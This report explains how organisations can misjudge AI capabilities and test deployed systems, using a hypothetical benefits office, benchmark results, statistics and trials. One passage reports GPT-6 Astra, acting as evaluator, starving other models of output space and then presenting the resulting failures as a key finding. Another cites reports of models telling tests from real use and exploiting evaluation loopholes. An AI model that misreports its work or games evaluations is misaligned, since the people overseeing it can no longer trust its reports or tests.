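# Misjudging what AI systems can do: how organisations can measure the gap and how it affects decisions

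## What it means to misjudge an AI system

Misjudging an AI system means overestimating or underestimating what it can do. A hospital may believe that its dictation software gets drug names right more often than it does, while a law firm may pay people for work that software it already owns would do well. Organisations act on such beliefs when they buy AI tools, set staffing levels and decide which results to check. According to Census Bureau figures in Lichtenberg's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026), a quarter of US business establishments now use AI in some part of their business, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms. Gallup's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) found in August that 53% of US employees use AI at work at least a few times a year, 32% a few times a week or more, and 16% daily.

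### Capability, belief and reliance

A hypothetical benefits office receives 1,000 claims a week, each with a file containing an application form, bank statements, and letters from doctors and landlords. The office buys a tool that uses a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, to summarise each file on one page. The managers try it on 30 files, find nothing missing, and conclude that it leaves out something important in perhaps 5 files out of 1,000. It actually leaves out something that would change the decision in 40 out of 1,000, mostly because the office's scanner reproduces handwritten doctors' letters poorly. At that rate, a trial of 30 files would find no such omissions about three times in ten. The caseworkers used to read every file, but within a couple of months they decide from the summaries alone, and the office gets about 40 claims a week wrong.

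The tool's capability is how well it performs a stated task under stated conditions, including how often and how badly it fails. Here it makes 40 decisive omissions per 1,000 files. The managers believe it makes 5 per 1,000, and the difference between the two figures is the comprehension gap. Reliance is acting on the output, which an observer can measure by watching the caseworkers. Capability in this sense belongs to the deployed system, meaning the AI model together with the software, data, instructions and staff procedures through which the office uses it. Another office could run the same model on typed forms and have almost no omissions.

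Any of these can go wrong while the others are fine. Suppose the tool is just as bad, but the managers know the figure and have caseworkers read every file. The office has wasted money on a poor tool, but no claimant is worse off. Or suppose the tool is good, with 2 decisive omissions per 1,000, and the managers think it makes none, but a regulation requires caseworkers to read the file before they decide. The managers' belief is wrong but does no harm unless someone uses it to justify scrapping the regulation.

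People can also rely on a tool too much or too little even when they judge it correctly. Suppose the tool is good, everybody knows that its few omissions come from files with handwritten letters, and the office tells caseworkers to read those files. The caseworkers still don't read them, because they have 60 claims to close in a day. Other caseworkers might know that the summaries are excellent and still read everything, because they could lose their jobs over a missed fact but not over a slow week. *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's 2004 review of research on how people work with automated machinery, allows for gaps of this kind between attitude and action. It notes that an operator may trust the automation and intend to use it, but lack the time to engage it or find that engaging it takes more effort than it saves.

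The three do affect each other. Once caseworkers stop reading files, hardly any evidence about omissions reaches the managers. If one in ten of the 40 claimants appeals, the managers hear of 4 bad decisions a week. That is close to the 5 they expected, so they take it as confirmation. They would probably hear of fewer than 4, since a claimant who got too much money has no reason to appeal.

### Knowing what a system does and knowing how it works

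A caseworker who has compared 500 summaries with the files behind them can say that the tool leaves out details from handwritten letters, gets dates right and almost always includes savings, even if she has no idea what a language model is. An engineer at the vendor can explain how the company trained the model and why it writes fluently even when it has little evidence, but he can't say how many of this office's summaries lack a decisive fact, because he has never seen the files.

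Lee and See make a similar distinction between "performance" information, which describes what the automation does, including how reliable and predictable it is, and "process" information, which describes how it operates. People can estimate performance from their understanding of the mechanism, or guess at the mechanism from the performance they observe, but either inference can be wrong.

The caseworker's knowledge is more useful than the engineer's for deciding whether to act on an ordinary summary, but it is not enough when conditions change. If the tool ignores everything after page 50 and the office has never had a file longer than 40 pages, a tally of past summaries won't reveal the problem, but the engineer could quickly predict it.

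Organisations that train or test their staff often miss this distinction. In *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed*, Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) distinguish knowing that language models "hallucinate" (produce false statements that look sound) from catching a hallucination in one's own work under time pressure. They also cite a 2024 review that found 16 scales for measuring "AI literacy", only 3 of which had people perform a task. Most instruments in the field rely on self-ratings, which measure what people believe about their skill. An office that sends its caseworkers on a course about language models and finds that they feel more confident afterwards has therefore learned very little about whether they would notice a missing doctor's letter.

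### Whose beliefs matter

Four groups of people take decisions that depend on a belief about capability.

| Group | Decision | In the benefits office |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Buyers | Whether to acquire a system, and for what task | The purchasing team chooses the summarising tool |
| Managers | Where the system fits into the work, how many staff to keep, what they must check | The head of claims raises the daily load from 30 claims to 60 |
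| Users | Whether to accept, check or discard a particular output | A caseworker decides from the summary or opens the file |
| Reviewers | Whether a finished decision, or the whole arrangement, should stand | An appeals officer or auditor reopens a refused claim |

People judge an AI system from different evidence, most of it partial. A buyer usually has a demonstration and the vendor's accuracy figures. Even an honest accuracy figure is not enough to predict the office's results, because those will depend on the tool and the caseworkers together. Peh and colleagues cite an experiment in which an AI's accuracy alone did not predict the accuracy of a person working with it.

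Managers may have little first-hand experience with which to judge an AI system. *Firm Data on AI* (Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues, 2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives at US, UK, German and Australian firms. More than two thirds regularly use AI, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week. That is probably too little to learn where a tool fails, especially on tasks the executive never does. Executives can still be well informed if someone else tests the tool and gives them the results.

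Users see the most output, but their employers often tell them little about what to do with it. In Gallup's August figures, only 26% of US employees said that their organisation had communicated a clear plan for integrating AI. While 53% use AI at work, only 49% said that their organisation had introduced AI tools, so some employees use AI even though, as far as they know, their employer has not introduced any. These employees act as buyer, manager and user, and there may well be no reviewer. Where reviewers exist, they tend to see the cases that somebody complained about, which are a skewed sample of the cases that went wrong.

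### Use, misuse, disuse and abuse

People misjudged automated systems long before language models existed. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, found this in cockpits, on ships' bridges and in paper mills. In 1997 Parasuraman and Riley sorted people's dealings with automation into use, misuse, disuse and abuse, and the field still uses these terms.

Use is an operator's voluntary decision to switch automation on or off. Misuse is relying on it too much, which can lead people to stop monitoring it properly or to make biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when its automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is neglecting automation or using it too little, as when operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers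 and lost much of their potential benefit.

Parasuraman and Riley trace disuse most often to false alarms, and they blame designers who set an alarm's sensitivity without considering how rare the thing it detects is. Suppose 10 claims in 1,000 are fraudulent, and a fraud detector flags 90% of the fraudulent claims and 5% of the honest ones. It will flag 9 fraudulent claims and about 50 honest ones. The vendor can truthfully advertise that the detector catches 90% of fraud, but fewer than one in six of its flags is right. Caseworkers who investigate a few dozen flags will sensibly start to ignore them, including the 9 that are right.

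Designers and managers, rather than operators, commit abuse when they automate a function without due regard for how it affects the performance of the people who remain. The operator's job then becomes whatever the automation leaves over. Parasuraman and Riley add that abuse can itself promote misuse and disuse. In the benefits office, for example, if the head of claims doubles the daily load because caseworkers now have the summaries, no caseworker has time to open the files. An auditor who looked only at the caseworkers would attribute the unopened files to carelessness.

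More recent researchers mostly use the term overreliance for what Parasuraman and Riley called misuse. Overreliance means following AI output when it is wrong, and underreliance means rejecting it when it is right. Decision theorists define the terms more strictly, as following AI output more often (overreliance) or less often (underreliance) than an ideal judge with the same information would.

Neither misuse nor disuse has to come from a wrong belief about the machine. *Operators' automation usage decisions and the sources of misuse and disuse* (2002), a book chapter on how operators choose between automated and manual control, lists among the causes that people may not recognise that they have a choice, and that they may misestimate how useful the automated or the manual option is. A caseworker can have an accurate idea of the tool and still rely on its summary because she doesn't realise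 that she may open the file. Whether relying on the tool is a mistake also depends on how well people do without it. If caseworkers who read whole files miss a decisive fact in 60 claims out of 1,000, then deciding from one-page summaries that lose such a fact in 40 is an improvement, provided the caseworkers miss nothing in the summaries, even though the managers' estimate was wrong.

### Trust that matches the system

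Lee and See define trust as an attitude, roughly the expectation that a person or machine will help someone reach their goals when the outcome is uncertain and they have something to lose. In their account, beliefs about the automation shape trust, trust shapes the intention to rely on the automation, and intention leads to behaviour if time, workload and other conditions allow. They call trust that exceeds what the automation can do "overtrust", which may lead to misuse, and trust that falls short of it "distrust", which may lead to disuse.

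They describe several ways in which trust can fit or fail to fit:

- Calibration is the match between a person's trust and the automation's capabilities. In numbers, a well-calibrated manager who feels 96% sure that a summary is complete turns out to be right 96% of the time.
- Resolution is how finely trust tracks differences in capability. A purchasing team has poor resolution if it feels about equally comfortable with a tool that loses 40 facts per 1,000 files and one that loses 4.
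- Functional specificity means that trust attaches to particular functions. A caseworker who trusts the tool on bank statements and doubts it on handwriting has it, and one who trusts "the AI" does not.
- Temporal specificity means that trust moves when capability moves, for instance after the vendor replaces the underlying model overnight.

An office could know an AI system's average error rate exactly and still misjudge where the errors occur. Managers who know that the overall omission rate is 4%, but not that the omissions cluster in doctors' letters, will spread their checks evenly across the files and waste most of those checks.

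Trust is an attitude, so asking people about it is a poor substitute for watching what they do. Lee and See report a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman that compared people by their scores on a questionnaire about complacency towards automation. In one condition, the people who scored as more complacent caught 53.4% of the automation's failures, compared with 18.7% for those who scored as less complacent. This is one surprising result and may not generalise, but it should discourage managers from using a staff survey to find out who is checking the files.

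### Automation bias and algorithm aversion

Automation bias is the tendency to favour automated output over contrary evidence, or to miss what the automation did not flag. The first leads to errors of commission. For example, a caseworker refuses a claim because an automated summary gives the claimant's savings as £20,000, although the bank statement in the file shows £2,000. The second leads to errors of omission. For example, the summary leaves out a doctor's letter, and the caseworker never learns that there was one. Telling staff to query anything that looks odd may catch the wrong savings figure, but it will not catch the missing letter, because a summary without the letter looks normal.

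Algorithm aversion is the tendency to reject advice from an algorithm that one would accept from a person. A caseworker who ignores AI-generated summaries because she has found mistakes in them is not showing algorithm aversion if she would also ignore summaries from a colleague with the same record of mistakes. Some experiments find the opposite preference, which researchers call algorithm appreciation.

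Both terms describe tendencies in people, and people can be too quick to infer them from behaviour. Caseworkers who decide from summaries may be showing automation bias, but a load of 60 claims a day would make people without that bias do the same. The head of claims could find out which explanation is right by cutting the load back to 30 for a month and counting how many files the caseworkers open.

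## How to test what a deployed AI system can do

The benefits office's managers misjudged their summarising tool because they tried it on only 30 files. The vendor's benchmark scores would probably have misled them too. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare AI models. To find out how often the tool will fail on the office's files, the managers need a local test, in which they run the tool on the office's own cases and grade the results by the standard they apply to staff.

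### Why a benchmark score is not enough

Benchmark tasks differ from office tasks, even when their makers try to imitate professional work. The APEX-Agents benchmark, for example, has tasks for investment banking analysts, management consultants and corporate lawyers. Professionals wrote the tasks, and reviewers then revised them, partly with language models, to make them harder. It is unclear how far this made them unrepresentative of actual work, according to *What do economic value benchmarks tell us* by Epoch AI, a research group that measures AI progress. Epoch AI also checks the quality of benchmarks. Mantell and Stewart (2026) list its verdicts on eight of them in *The Epoch Brief*: it verified one, found three flawed, and had too little information to judge four.

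Overall scores also average over very different abilities. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* breaks down Epoch's index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra beat Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 by 166 to 164 overall, but lost by 164 to 167 on software engineering. A firm choosing between them for writing software would have picked the weaker model if it had gone by the overall score.

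Average scores can also hide failures on easy tasks. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 questions that most people can answer in about a minute without specialist knowledge, such as how many mugs in a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in 136 groups of four, and the questions within a group differ only in details such as names, the order of clauses or the layout of an image. The Google team tested each of 18 models six times on every question.

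The usual score is the share of individual answers that are correct, and the five best models scored 96% to 98% on it. The team also calculated the chance that a model answers all four questions in a group correctly four times each, which takes 16 correct answers. The same five models averaged 85.8% on this stricter measure, because occasional errors lower it sharply. For example, if a model gets a question right in five runs out of six, four runs picked at random from those six will all be right only a third of the time.

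| Model | Right on a single try | Right on all 16 tries |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 97.8% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon (Google) | 95.6% | 80.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (Anthropic) | 93.4% | 73.7% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 91.2% | 63.0% |

On average, about half of the shortfall came from questions that a model got wrong in all six runs, and half from questions that it got right in some runs and wrong in others. An office can find inconsistent answers by running the same file several times, but a system that makes the same mistake every time will look dependable. Success on similar questions was also a poor guide to whether a model would get another one right. When one of the twelve best models failed on a question in a group of four similar ones, it usually answered the other three correctly in every run.

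The benchmark contains far more traps than ordinary work does, because the team kept only questions that at least one of several earlier models had failed. These figures therefore don't show what error rate an office should expect in its own work. Individual human raters, working with pen and paper, got 90.8% of the original questions right.

A system can also fail by answering when it should admit it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis asks models factual questions and calculates how often they guess on the ones they can't answer correctly. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index...* (November 2026) gives a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra at maximum effort. Its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1...* (October 2026) gives 50% for Claude Opus 5.5 at maximum effort, and 11% for Gemini 4 Carbon and 4% for Gemini 4 Argon, both at high effort.

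Artificial Analysis calls this figure the "hallucination rate". A rate of 59% means that the model gave false answers to 59% of the questions it didn't know, not that 59% of all its answers were false. Suppose two models each know the answers to 70 questions out of 100. The first guesses on 59% of the other 30, so it gives about 18 false answers among 88, or one in five. The second guesses on only 4% of them, so it gives about 1 false answer among 71. A benchmark that counts only correct answers would score the two models equally, but a caseworker who has to act on the answers would much prefer the second.

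Even a good score goes out of date when the vendor changes the model or its settings. Kelly and colleagues had to leave Gemini 3.5 Flash out of their evaluation because Google had already withdrawn it and routed requests for it to Gemini 3.6 Flash. When they lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's reasoning effort from high to low, so that it did less work before answering, its score on the 16-try measure fell from 80.5% to 63.1%. A vendor could save money by selling the model at the low setting while advertising the high one.

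A benchmark usually tests a model without the staff who will use it, so the score is the same whether caseworkers catch half of the model's omissions or none.

### Epoch AI's test on its own work

Epoch AI has run something close to a local test on its own work. Its article *How close is AI to taking my job* proposes picking tasks that people do regularly at work, seeing how well AI does them, and checking again as models improve. In October 2026 the group gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics and drafting short research articles. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the two best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria Epoch would use to judge an employee's work.

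That doesn't mean the models could do 65% of the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every one of these pieces if a person had submitted it, and the models may have met mostly the easier items. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra allowed the models it was evaluating so little text that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. A manager who skimmed the write-up might well have believed that finding.

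The exercise also showed where Epoch could use AI more. Epoch dropped a basic charting task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually made an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step.

Epoch repeated the test in November with newer models, and Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, found that none of the six met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models reached the level of a contractor at analysing a data centre. In research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stopped at first attempts and had trouble identifying the key findings. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two are roughly level on Epoch's benchmark index, and GPT-6.2 Astra scores much higher on Humanity's First Exam. A buyer could conclude that either model is better, or that they are equally good, depending on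 which of these results they read. Epoch's scores can't show which model is better for a benefits office, which does very different work, but the office can use the same method.

### Defining the task and choosing the cases

A local test starts with a written statement of the task and of the errors that matter. The benefits office could specify that a caseworker who reads the summary should reach the same decision as one who reads the whole file, because "summarises files well" is too vague to grade. The serious errors are then omissions or false statements that would change the decision. A misspelt street name is a minor error. A refusal to summarise loses the caseworker only a few minutes, because they can see that there is no summary and open the file. In Humanity's First Exam, Claude Opus 5.5 refused in 1.6% of runs, and the main score counts refusals as failures, just like wrong answers.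 The office should count refusals separately.

The organisation should also decide beforehand what error rate it will accept, since people easily find reasons to keep a tool they have already paid for. The right limit depends on how often caseworkers miss a decisive fact when they read the whole file themselves.

The test cases should be real files drawn at random from recent months, not chosen by the vendor or an enthusiastic manager. The office should scan them with its own scanner and test them with the model version, instructions and settings it will actually use. It would also be wise to withhold the test files from the vendor, who might otherwise tune the product to them. Kelly and colleagues published only 112 of their 544 questions for a similar reason.

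A random sample contains few rare cases, so the office should draw extra ones. If 10% of files contain handwritten letters, a random sample of 200 would include only about 20 such files. The office could instead draw 100 files with handwriting and 100 without. If the tool fails on 36 of the files with handwriting and 1 of the others, the raw failure rate is 18.5%. This is far higher than the rate across the office's whole workload, because half the sample has handwriting but only 10% of all files do. Weighting each group by its share of the workload gives 0.1 × 36% + 0.9 × 1% = 4.5%.

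Staff can suggest which rare cases to include, but the office should not rely only on their sense of what is difficult. In the trials for Humanity's First Exam, people were least accurate on mathematical and algorithmic questions (76%) and most accurate on questions about images (84%). The order was reversed for the models, which got 98% on the mathematical questions and 83% on the images. The two groups answered somewhat different sets of questions, so only the order of the categories is comparable. A caseworker might reasonably fill the test with complicated income calculations and not think to include a badly scanned form.

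### Grading the results

Graders should not know which work came from the AI. The office could have caseworkers summarise some of the test files, put all the summaries into the same format, and mix them together. Grading the caseworkers' summaries also shows how often staff fail by the same standard, which managers often don't know. Two people should grade at least some of the summaries independently. If they often disagree about what counts as a decisive omission, the definition needs revising.

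Graders need to compare each summary with the file, since a wrong summary may look fine. On Humanity's First Exam, 40% of wrong model answers were off by one or had a single wrong element. Someone who reads only the summary could easily miss an error that small in a savings figure.

Using another AI model as the grader is cheaper but introduces its own errors. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), a study of benchmarks that use AI judges, found that differences between the systems under test accounted for only 4.1% to 4.5% of the variation in scores on two well-known benchmarks. Adding test questions helps only up to a point, because a judge that gives higher scores to one system's style will tend to do so on every question, and the bias won't average out. Adding a different judge helps more. On one benchmark, a single judge needed 153 questions to match the reliability of two judges with 30.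 On the study's other three benchmarks, no number of questions made a single judge reliable by the usual standard, although this result depends on which judges the study considered.

AI graders may also score AI work too highly. In Epoch's November test, models ranked their own output above better work by people. An office can use an AI grader to sort through the results of a large test, but people should regrade a random sample, including summaries that the AI grader passed.

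It should also run the tool on at least some of the files several times to find out whether the result varies. But one run on each of 1,000 files is better than five runs on each of 200, because the extra runs only show how consistent the tool is on those 200 files, not how it handles the other 800.

### What a count of errors can show

Suppose the tool makes 6 decisive errors in a random sample of 200 files. The observed rate is 3%, but another sample would probably have given a different number. Statisticians express this uncertainty with a 95% confidence interval, a range from a method that captures the true rate in about 95 out of 100 repeated samples. For rare errors the Wilson interval is a good choice:

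(p + z²/2n ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the observed error rate, n is the number of cases, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.03 and n = 200, the centre is 3.9% and the margin is 2.5 percentage points, so the interval runs from about 1.4% to 6.4%. For an office with 1,000 claims a week, that is between 14 and 64 bad summaries a week. The simpler formula in many textbooks, p ± z √(p(1 − p)/n), gives 0.6% to 5.4%. It is too optimistic when errors are rare, and it fails when there are none, because the margin becomes zero.

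A system that makes no errors in a test may still make a fair number in use. If the true error rate is r, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent cases is (1 − r)ⁿ. With a true rate of 1%, the chance of seeing none in 300 cases is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, so a rate of about 1% is still just plausible after 300 error-free cases. As a rule of thumb, the true rate could be as high as about 3/n after n error-free cases. The Wilson formula gives a slightly higher limit, 1.3% for 300 cases, because it allows for error in both directions. The managers' 30 error-free files were compatible with a failure rate of nearly 10%. To support their belief that the tool failed on only 5 files in 1,000, they would have needed about 600 files without a failure.

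| Result | What it suggests about the true error rate |
| --- | --- |
| 0 errors in 30 cases | Up to about 10% |
| 0 errors in 300 cases | Up to about 1% |
| 6 errors in 200 cases | About 1.4% to 6.4% |
| 24 errors in 800 cases | About 2.0% to 4.4% |

The last two rows show that halving the width of the interval takes about four times as many cases. Drawing extra rare cases can also make the estimate of the overall rate less precise. In the sample of 100 handwritten and 100 typed files, 1 failure among the typed files gives an interval of 0.2% to 5.4% for their failure rate. Typed files make up 90% of the workload, so the office still knows its overall rate only roughly, although it has learned a lot about handwriting.

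Small tests are a particularly poor way to choose between products. If one tool makes 6 errors in 200 files and another makes 12 in a different 200, the difference could easily be due to chance. Running both tools on the same files helps, because the office can then look only at the files where only one tool failed.

These intervals account only for chance variation in which cases were sampled, not for a poorly chosen sample, careless grading or a later change to the model.

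### Running the system silently

After a test on old files, the office can run the tool on live claims without showing its summaries to the caseworkers deciding those claims. This exposes problems that the old files don't contain, such as a new application form or a misaligned scanner. Claimants are not at risk, because the caseworkers still read the files.

The office will also want a grader to review the claims where the summary conflicts with the caseworker's decision, without assuming that the caseworker was right. The grader should also check a random sample of the claims where the two agree, because the system and the caseworker may both have missed the same letter.

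Silent running may have a further advantage with newer models, which have less chance of telling a test from real use when the cases are live and arrive in the usual way. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) observe in the second *International AI Safety Report* that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. They mainly worry that developers could miss dangerous capabilities, and this problem is unlikely to matter much for a tool that summarises benefit claims.

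### Testing staff and system together

Silent running can't show what happens once caseworkers see the summaries. They might catch most of the omissions, or they might stop reading the files. To find out, the office has to compare decisions made with the tool to decisions made without it.

*Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening...* (Gommers and colleagues, 2026) reports a Swedish trial that randomly assigned about 106,000 women to one of two breast cancer screening procedures. In the control group, two radiologists read each mammogram without AI. In the other group, an AI system scored each mammogram for risk and marked suspicious areas. One radiologist then read the mammograms with low scores, and two read those with high scores.

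Screening results alone can't show how many cancers the radiologists missed, so the researchers also counted cancers diagnosed between screenings. Radiologists with AI detected 80.5% of all the cancers at screening, compared with 73.8% for the pairs without it, and raised no more false alarms. Cancers between screenings were 12% less common in the AI group, at 1.55 per 1,000 women compared with 1.76, but the difference was not statistically significant. Earlier results from the trial had shown a 44% cut in the radiologists' reading workload, according to ecancer's January 2026 report on the full results.

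These figures apply to the whole arrangement, including the rule about when a second radiologist reads the image. A hospital that bought the same software but had only one radiologist read each image could not expect the same results. No one could have worked out the figures from the software's accuracy alone.

The benefits office could assign claims at random to be decided with or without summaries, and have someone who doesn't know which is which recheck the decisions against the files. But suppose the tool would cut wrong decisions from 6% to 4%. The office would need about 1,900 claims in each group for a four-in-five chance of detecting this. It handles that many claims in four weeks, but rechecking 3,800 files is a lot of work. (A comparison of this kind could also record the time taken, though measuring time saved has difficulties of its own.)

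An option that takes less work is to give caseworkers a smaller set of files that the office knows the tool fails on, mixed with ordinary ones, and count how many failures they catch. The choice of cases matters because careful and careless caseworkers will get nearly the same score if the tool's summary is right in nearly every test case. Peh and colleagues explain this using each case's "AI floor", the success rate of somebody who simply passes on the AI's output. If the floor is c, and a caseworker's own chance of success with the AI is P, the case yields only 1 − c/P of the information about the caseworker that it would yield if passing on the output never worked. With c = 0.8 and P = 0.9, that is 11%.

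Peh and colleagues recommend measuring the floor by running the AI alone on each case before using that case, enough times to put a statistical limit on its success rate. They also warn against testing only the laziest way of using the AI. For example, a caseworker might ask the AI to check its own summary, which takes little more effort than copying it.

### Monitoring and retesting

Once the tool is in use, complaints will reveal only some of its failures. The office can get better evidence by picking 50 claims at random each week and having someone read the whole file. If the tool still fails on 4% of files, these checks will find about 8 failures every four weeks. The office might decide to investigate whenever it finds 14 or more in a four-week period. It would then have a false alarm in about 3% of those periods. If the failure rate doubled to 8%, the office would have about a three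 in four chance of noticing within the first four weeks.

The office also needs to repeat the local test whenever the vendor updates the model or the office changes the instructions, the forms or the scanner. It should ask the vendor for notice of updates and, if possible, the right to keep using the old version until the test is done. A new version can make fewer errors overall and still fail on files that the old one handled well, so the office should compare the results file by file. Paying for a bigger model doesn't guarantee better results either. On Humanity's First Exam, Google's mid-range Gemini 4 Neon got all 16 answers right 85.8% of the time, compared with 80.5% for its flagship, Gemini 4 Carbon.

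### When there is no correct answer

Some AI output has no correct answer to grade it against. For example, the head of claims might ask a model whether caseworkers should phone or write to claimants who have left out a document. She could try both methods and count the replies, but for many decisions a trial is too slow or impossible.

Vardi and Sedoc (2026), in *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, propose testing how far such a recommendation holds up when the question changes. Their procedure, for choices between two options, has four stages:

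1. Ask the same question repeatedly and see whether the model keeps its preference.
2. Change details that should make no difference, such as the order of the options.
3. Make the situation more specific. In the benefits office, the claimant might be deaf, or might have moved house recently.
4. Broaden the situation or move to a related one, such as missing documents in housing applications.

A recommendation that changes in stage 1 or 2 has no support, because it depends on chance or wording. One that first changes in stage 3 has conditional support. For example, the office might generally follow the advice to phone claimants, but not when a claimant is deaf. A recommendation that changes only in stage 4 has support only for the original question, and one that does not change in any stage has strong support.

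Vardi and Sedoc tested the procedure on 100 questions about 22 topics, and on 40 more for which experts had judged in advance how widely the recommendation should hold. The procedure tended to give higher ratings to recommendations that the experts expected to hold more widely, and this trend was statistically clear for five of the six models tested. People answering independently also agreed with one another more often on recommendations with higher ratings. The ratings provided information that the model's stated confidence did not.

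A stable recommendation can still be wrong. A model biased towards phoning will recommend it however the head of claims words the question. Asking several models only partly solves this, because they can share a mistake. In one group of questions on Humanity's First Exam, 15 of the 18 models failed on the same version of a spatial puzzle, although they rarely failed on the other three versions. So the procedure is better at exposing bad recommendations than at confirming good ones. The office could also put the question to several experienced caseworkers before they see the model's answer. If they disagree, the model's confident recommendation deserves some suspicion.

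### What sellers know and buyers don't

Vendors usually know more about their products than buyers do, and they have reason to publish the good results and withhold the rest. Economists call the resulting problem a "market for lemons", after the American term for a bad used car. If buyers can't tell good products from bad, they will pay only what a product is worth on average. Sellers whose good products cost more to make may leave the market because that price is too low, which lowers average quality and leads buyers to offer even less.

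*When Life Gives You AI* (Erlei, Cau and colleagues, 2026) tested how people choose in such a market. The researchers recruited 330 people online, who each made 30 decisions about whether skin images showed cancer, whether to approve loans, and whether hotel reviews were fake. For each decision, participants could answer themselves or delegate to one of ten simulated AI systems, and they earned money for correct answers. Good systems were right 90% of the time and bad ones 15%. Based on earlier studies, the researchers expected people to be right about 55% of the time on their own.

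The pool contained three, six or nine bad systems, depending on the group, and participants were not told how many. Some participants saw no information about the systems, while others saw an accuracy label. All the good systems had a high accuracy label, but so did a third of the bad ones, just as a real product that does well on a benchmark can do badly in a customer's office. With six bad systems, for example, a participant who avoided low labels would choose from four good systems and two bad ones.

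| Bad systems in the pool | Chance that a random choice answers correctly | Chance after avoiding low labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 of 10 | 67.5% | 80.6% |
| 6 of 10 | 45% | 65% |
| 9 of 10 | 22.5% | 33.8% |

A participant who is right 55% of the time should therefore delegate when there are three bad systems, delegate only with the labels when there are six, and never delegate when there are nine.

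Participants without labels adjusted in the right direction but far too little. They overestimated the number of bad systems when there were few and underestimated it when there were many. As a result, they delegated too rarely in the good market and too often in the bad ones, and 30 rounds of feedback barely helped.

The labels did not significantly change how often people delegated, but they helped them choose better systems. When three of the systems were bad, participants with labels got about 1.2 more answers right out of 10 than those without. When six were bad, they got about 0.8 more. When nine were bad, the gain was small and not statistically significant. Even incomplete disclosure can therefore help buyers, as long as most products with good labels are good.

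The experiment was harsher than a real purchase in one respect, because the researchers replaced the pool of systems after every round and participants could never stay with a system they had found to be good. A real buyer can run a local test before signing a contract, and should be wary of a vendor that won't allow this. The experiment also held prices fixed and simulated the sellers, so it can't show whether good vendors would leave a real market.

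Another 30 participants faced nine bad systems and one good one, but saw both the accuracy label and a data-quality label, which together identified the good system with certainty. They got about 3 more answers right out of 10 than people in the same market without labels. Even so, they delegated only 57.7% of their decisions to a system that was right 90% of the time, so they missed about 5 correct answers out of 30.

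## How people form beliefs about what AI can do

Few people run a local test before they form an opinion of an AI system. A caseworker who has seen the summarising tool explain a difficult pension rule may conclude that it can also add up a claimant's income. If she has seen it get a postcode wrong, she may stop using it altogether. Both are examples of human generalisation, in which people use an AI system's answers on some tasks to judge how likely it is to succeed on others. She will also have heard about the tool from the vendor, her manager and the news, and some of what she heard will continue to affect her opinion however the tool performs.

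### Choosing tasks on the strength of a few answers

Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, proposed a way to measure what these inferences cost. A benchmark measures a system's accuracy on a fixed set of questions:

∑ p(x) t(x, f(x))

Here x is a question and f(x) is the system's answer. The term t is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and p(x) is the share of the benchmark that question x makes up, which is the same for every system. In ordinary use, people choose the questions, and they choose different ones for different systems. Accuracy in use is therefore

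∑ h(x | f) t(x, f(x))

where h(x | f) is the share of question x among the questions that people give to system f.

One AI system can do at least as well as another on every question and still be less accurate in use, because people use it for questions it gets wrong. Suppose Model A gets only arithmetic right, while Model B gets arithmetic and multivariable calculus right but fails at all single-variable calculus. People see Model A fail at calculus and use it only for arithmetic. They see Model B solve multivariable problems, which students learn after single-variable calculus, and assume it can do both.

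| | Model A | Model B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Accuracy on all 120 questions | 33% | 67% |
| Questions people give it | 40 | 120 |
| Right answers in use | 40 | 80 |
| Wrong answers in use | 0 | 40 |
| Accuracy in use | 100% | 67% |

Vafa and colleagues prove that a reversal is possible for any two systems where one does at least as well as the other on every question, as long as neither gets everything right or everything wrong. The proof doesn't show how often reversals happen. Lower accuracy also doesn't always make Model B the worse choice, since it gives 40 more right answers as well as 40 wrong ones. Someone looking for ideas might accept the wrong answers to get the extra right ones, but a benefits office probably wouldn't.

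To find out how people generalise, the researchers asked online participants how likely a language model was to answer a question correctly, showed them how a model had answered a different question, and asked again. They collected 18,972 of these judgements, covering 79 benchmark tasks. For most randomly chosen pairs of questions, people didn't change their estimate. How a model answers a question about a sitcom, for example, is no guide to its arithmetic. So the researchers trained BERT, a small language model, to find pairs that would change people's estimates. BERT predicted a 46% chance of a change after a wrong answer and a 32% chance after a right one.

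The researchers then used BERT's predictions to score how well people's beliefs would match the performance of eight language models of the time. The score is higher when people are confident about questions the model answers correctly and doubtful about those it gets wrong, and a weight sets how much the wrong answers count. When people needed to be 50% confident before using a model, GPT-4 scored best, at 0.569, and a small model called Alpaca scored worst, at 0.466. When mistakes were so serious that people needed to be 99% confident, Alpaca scored best, at 0.392, and GPT-4 scored worst, at 0.379.

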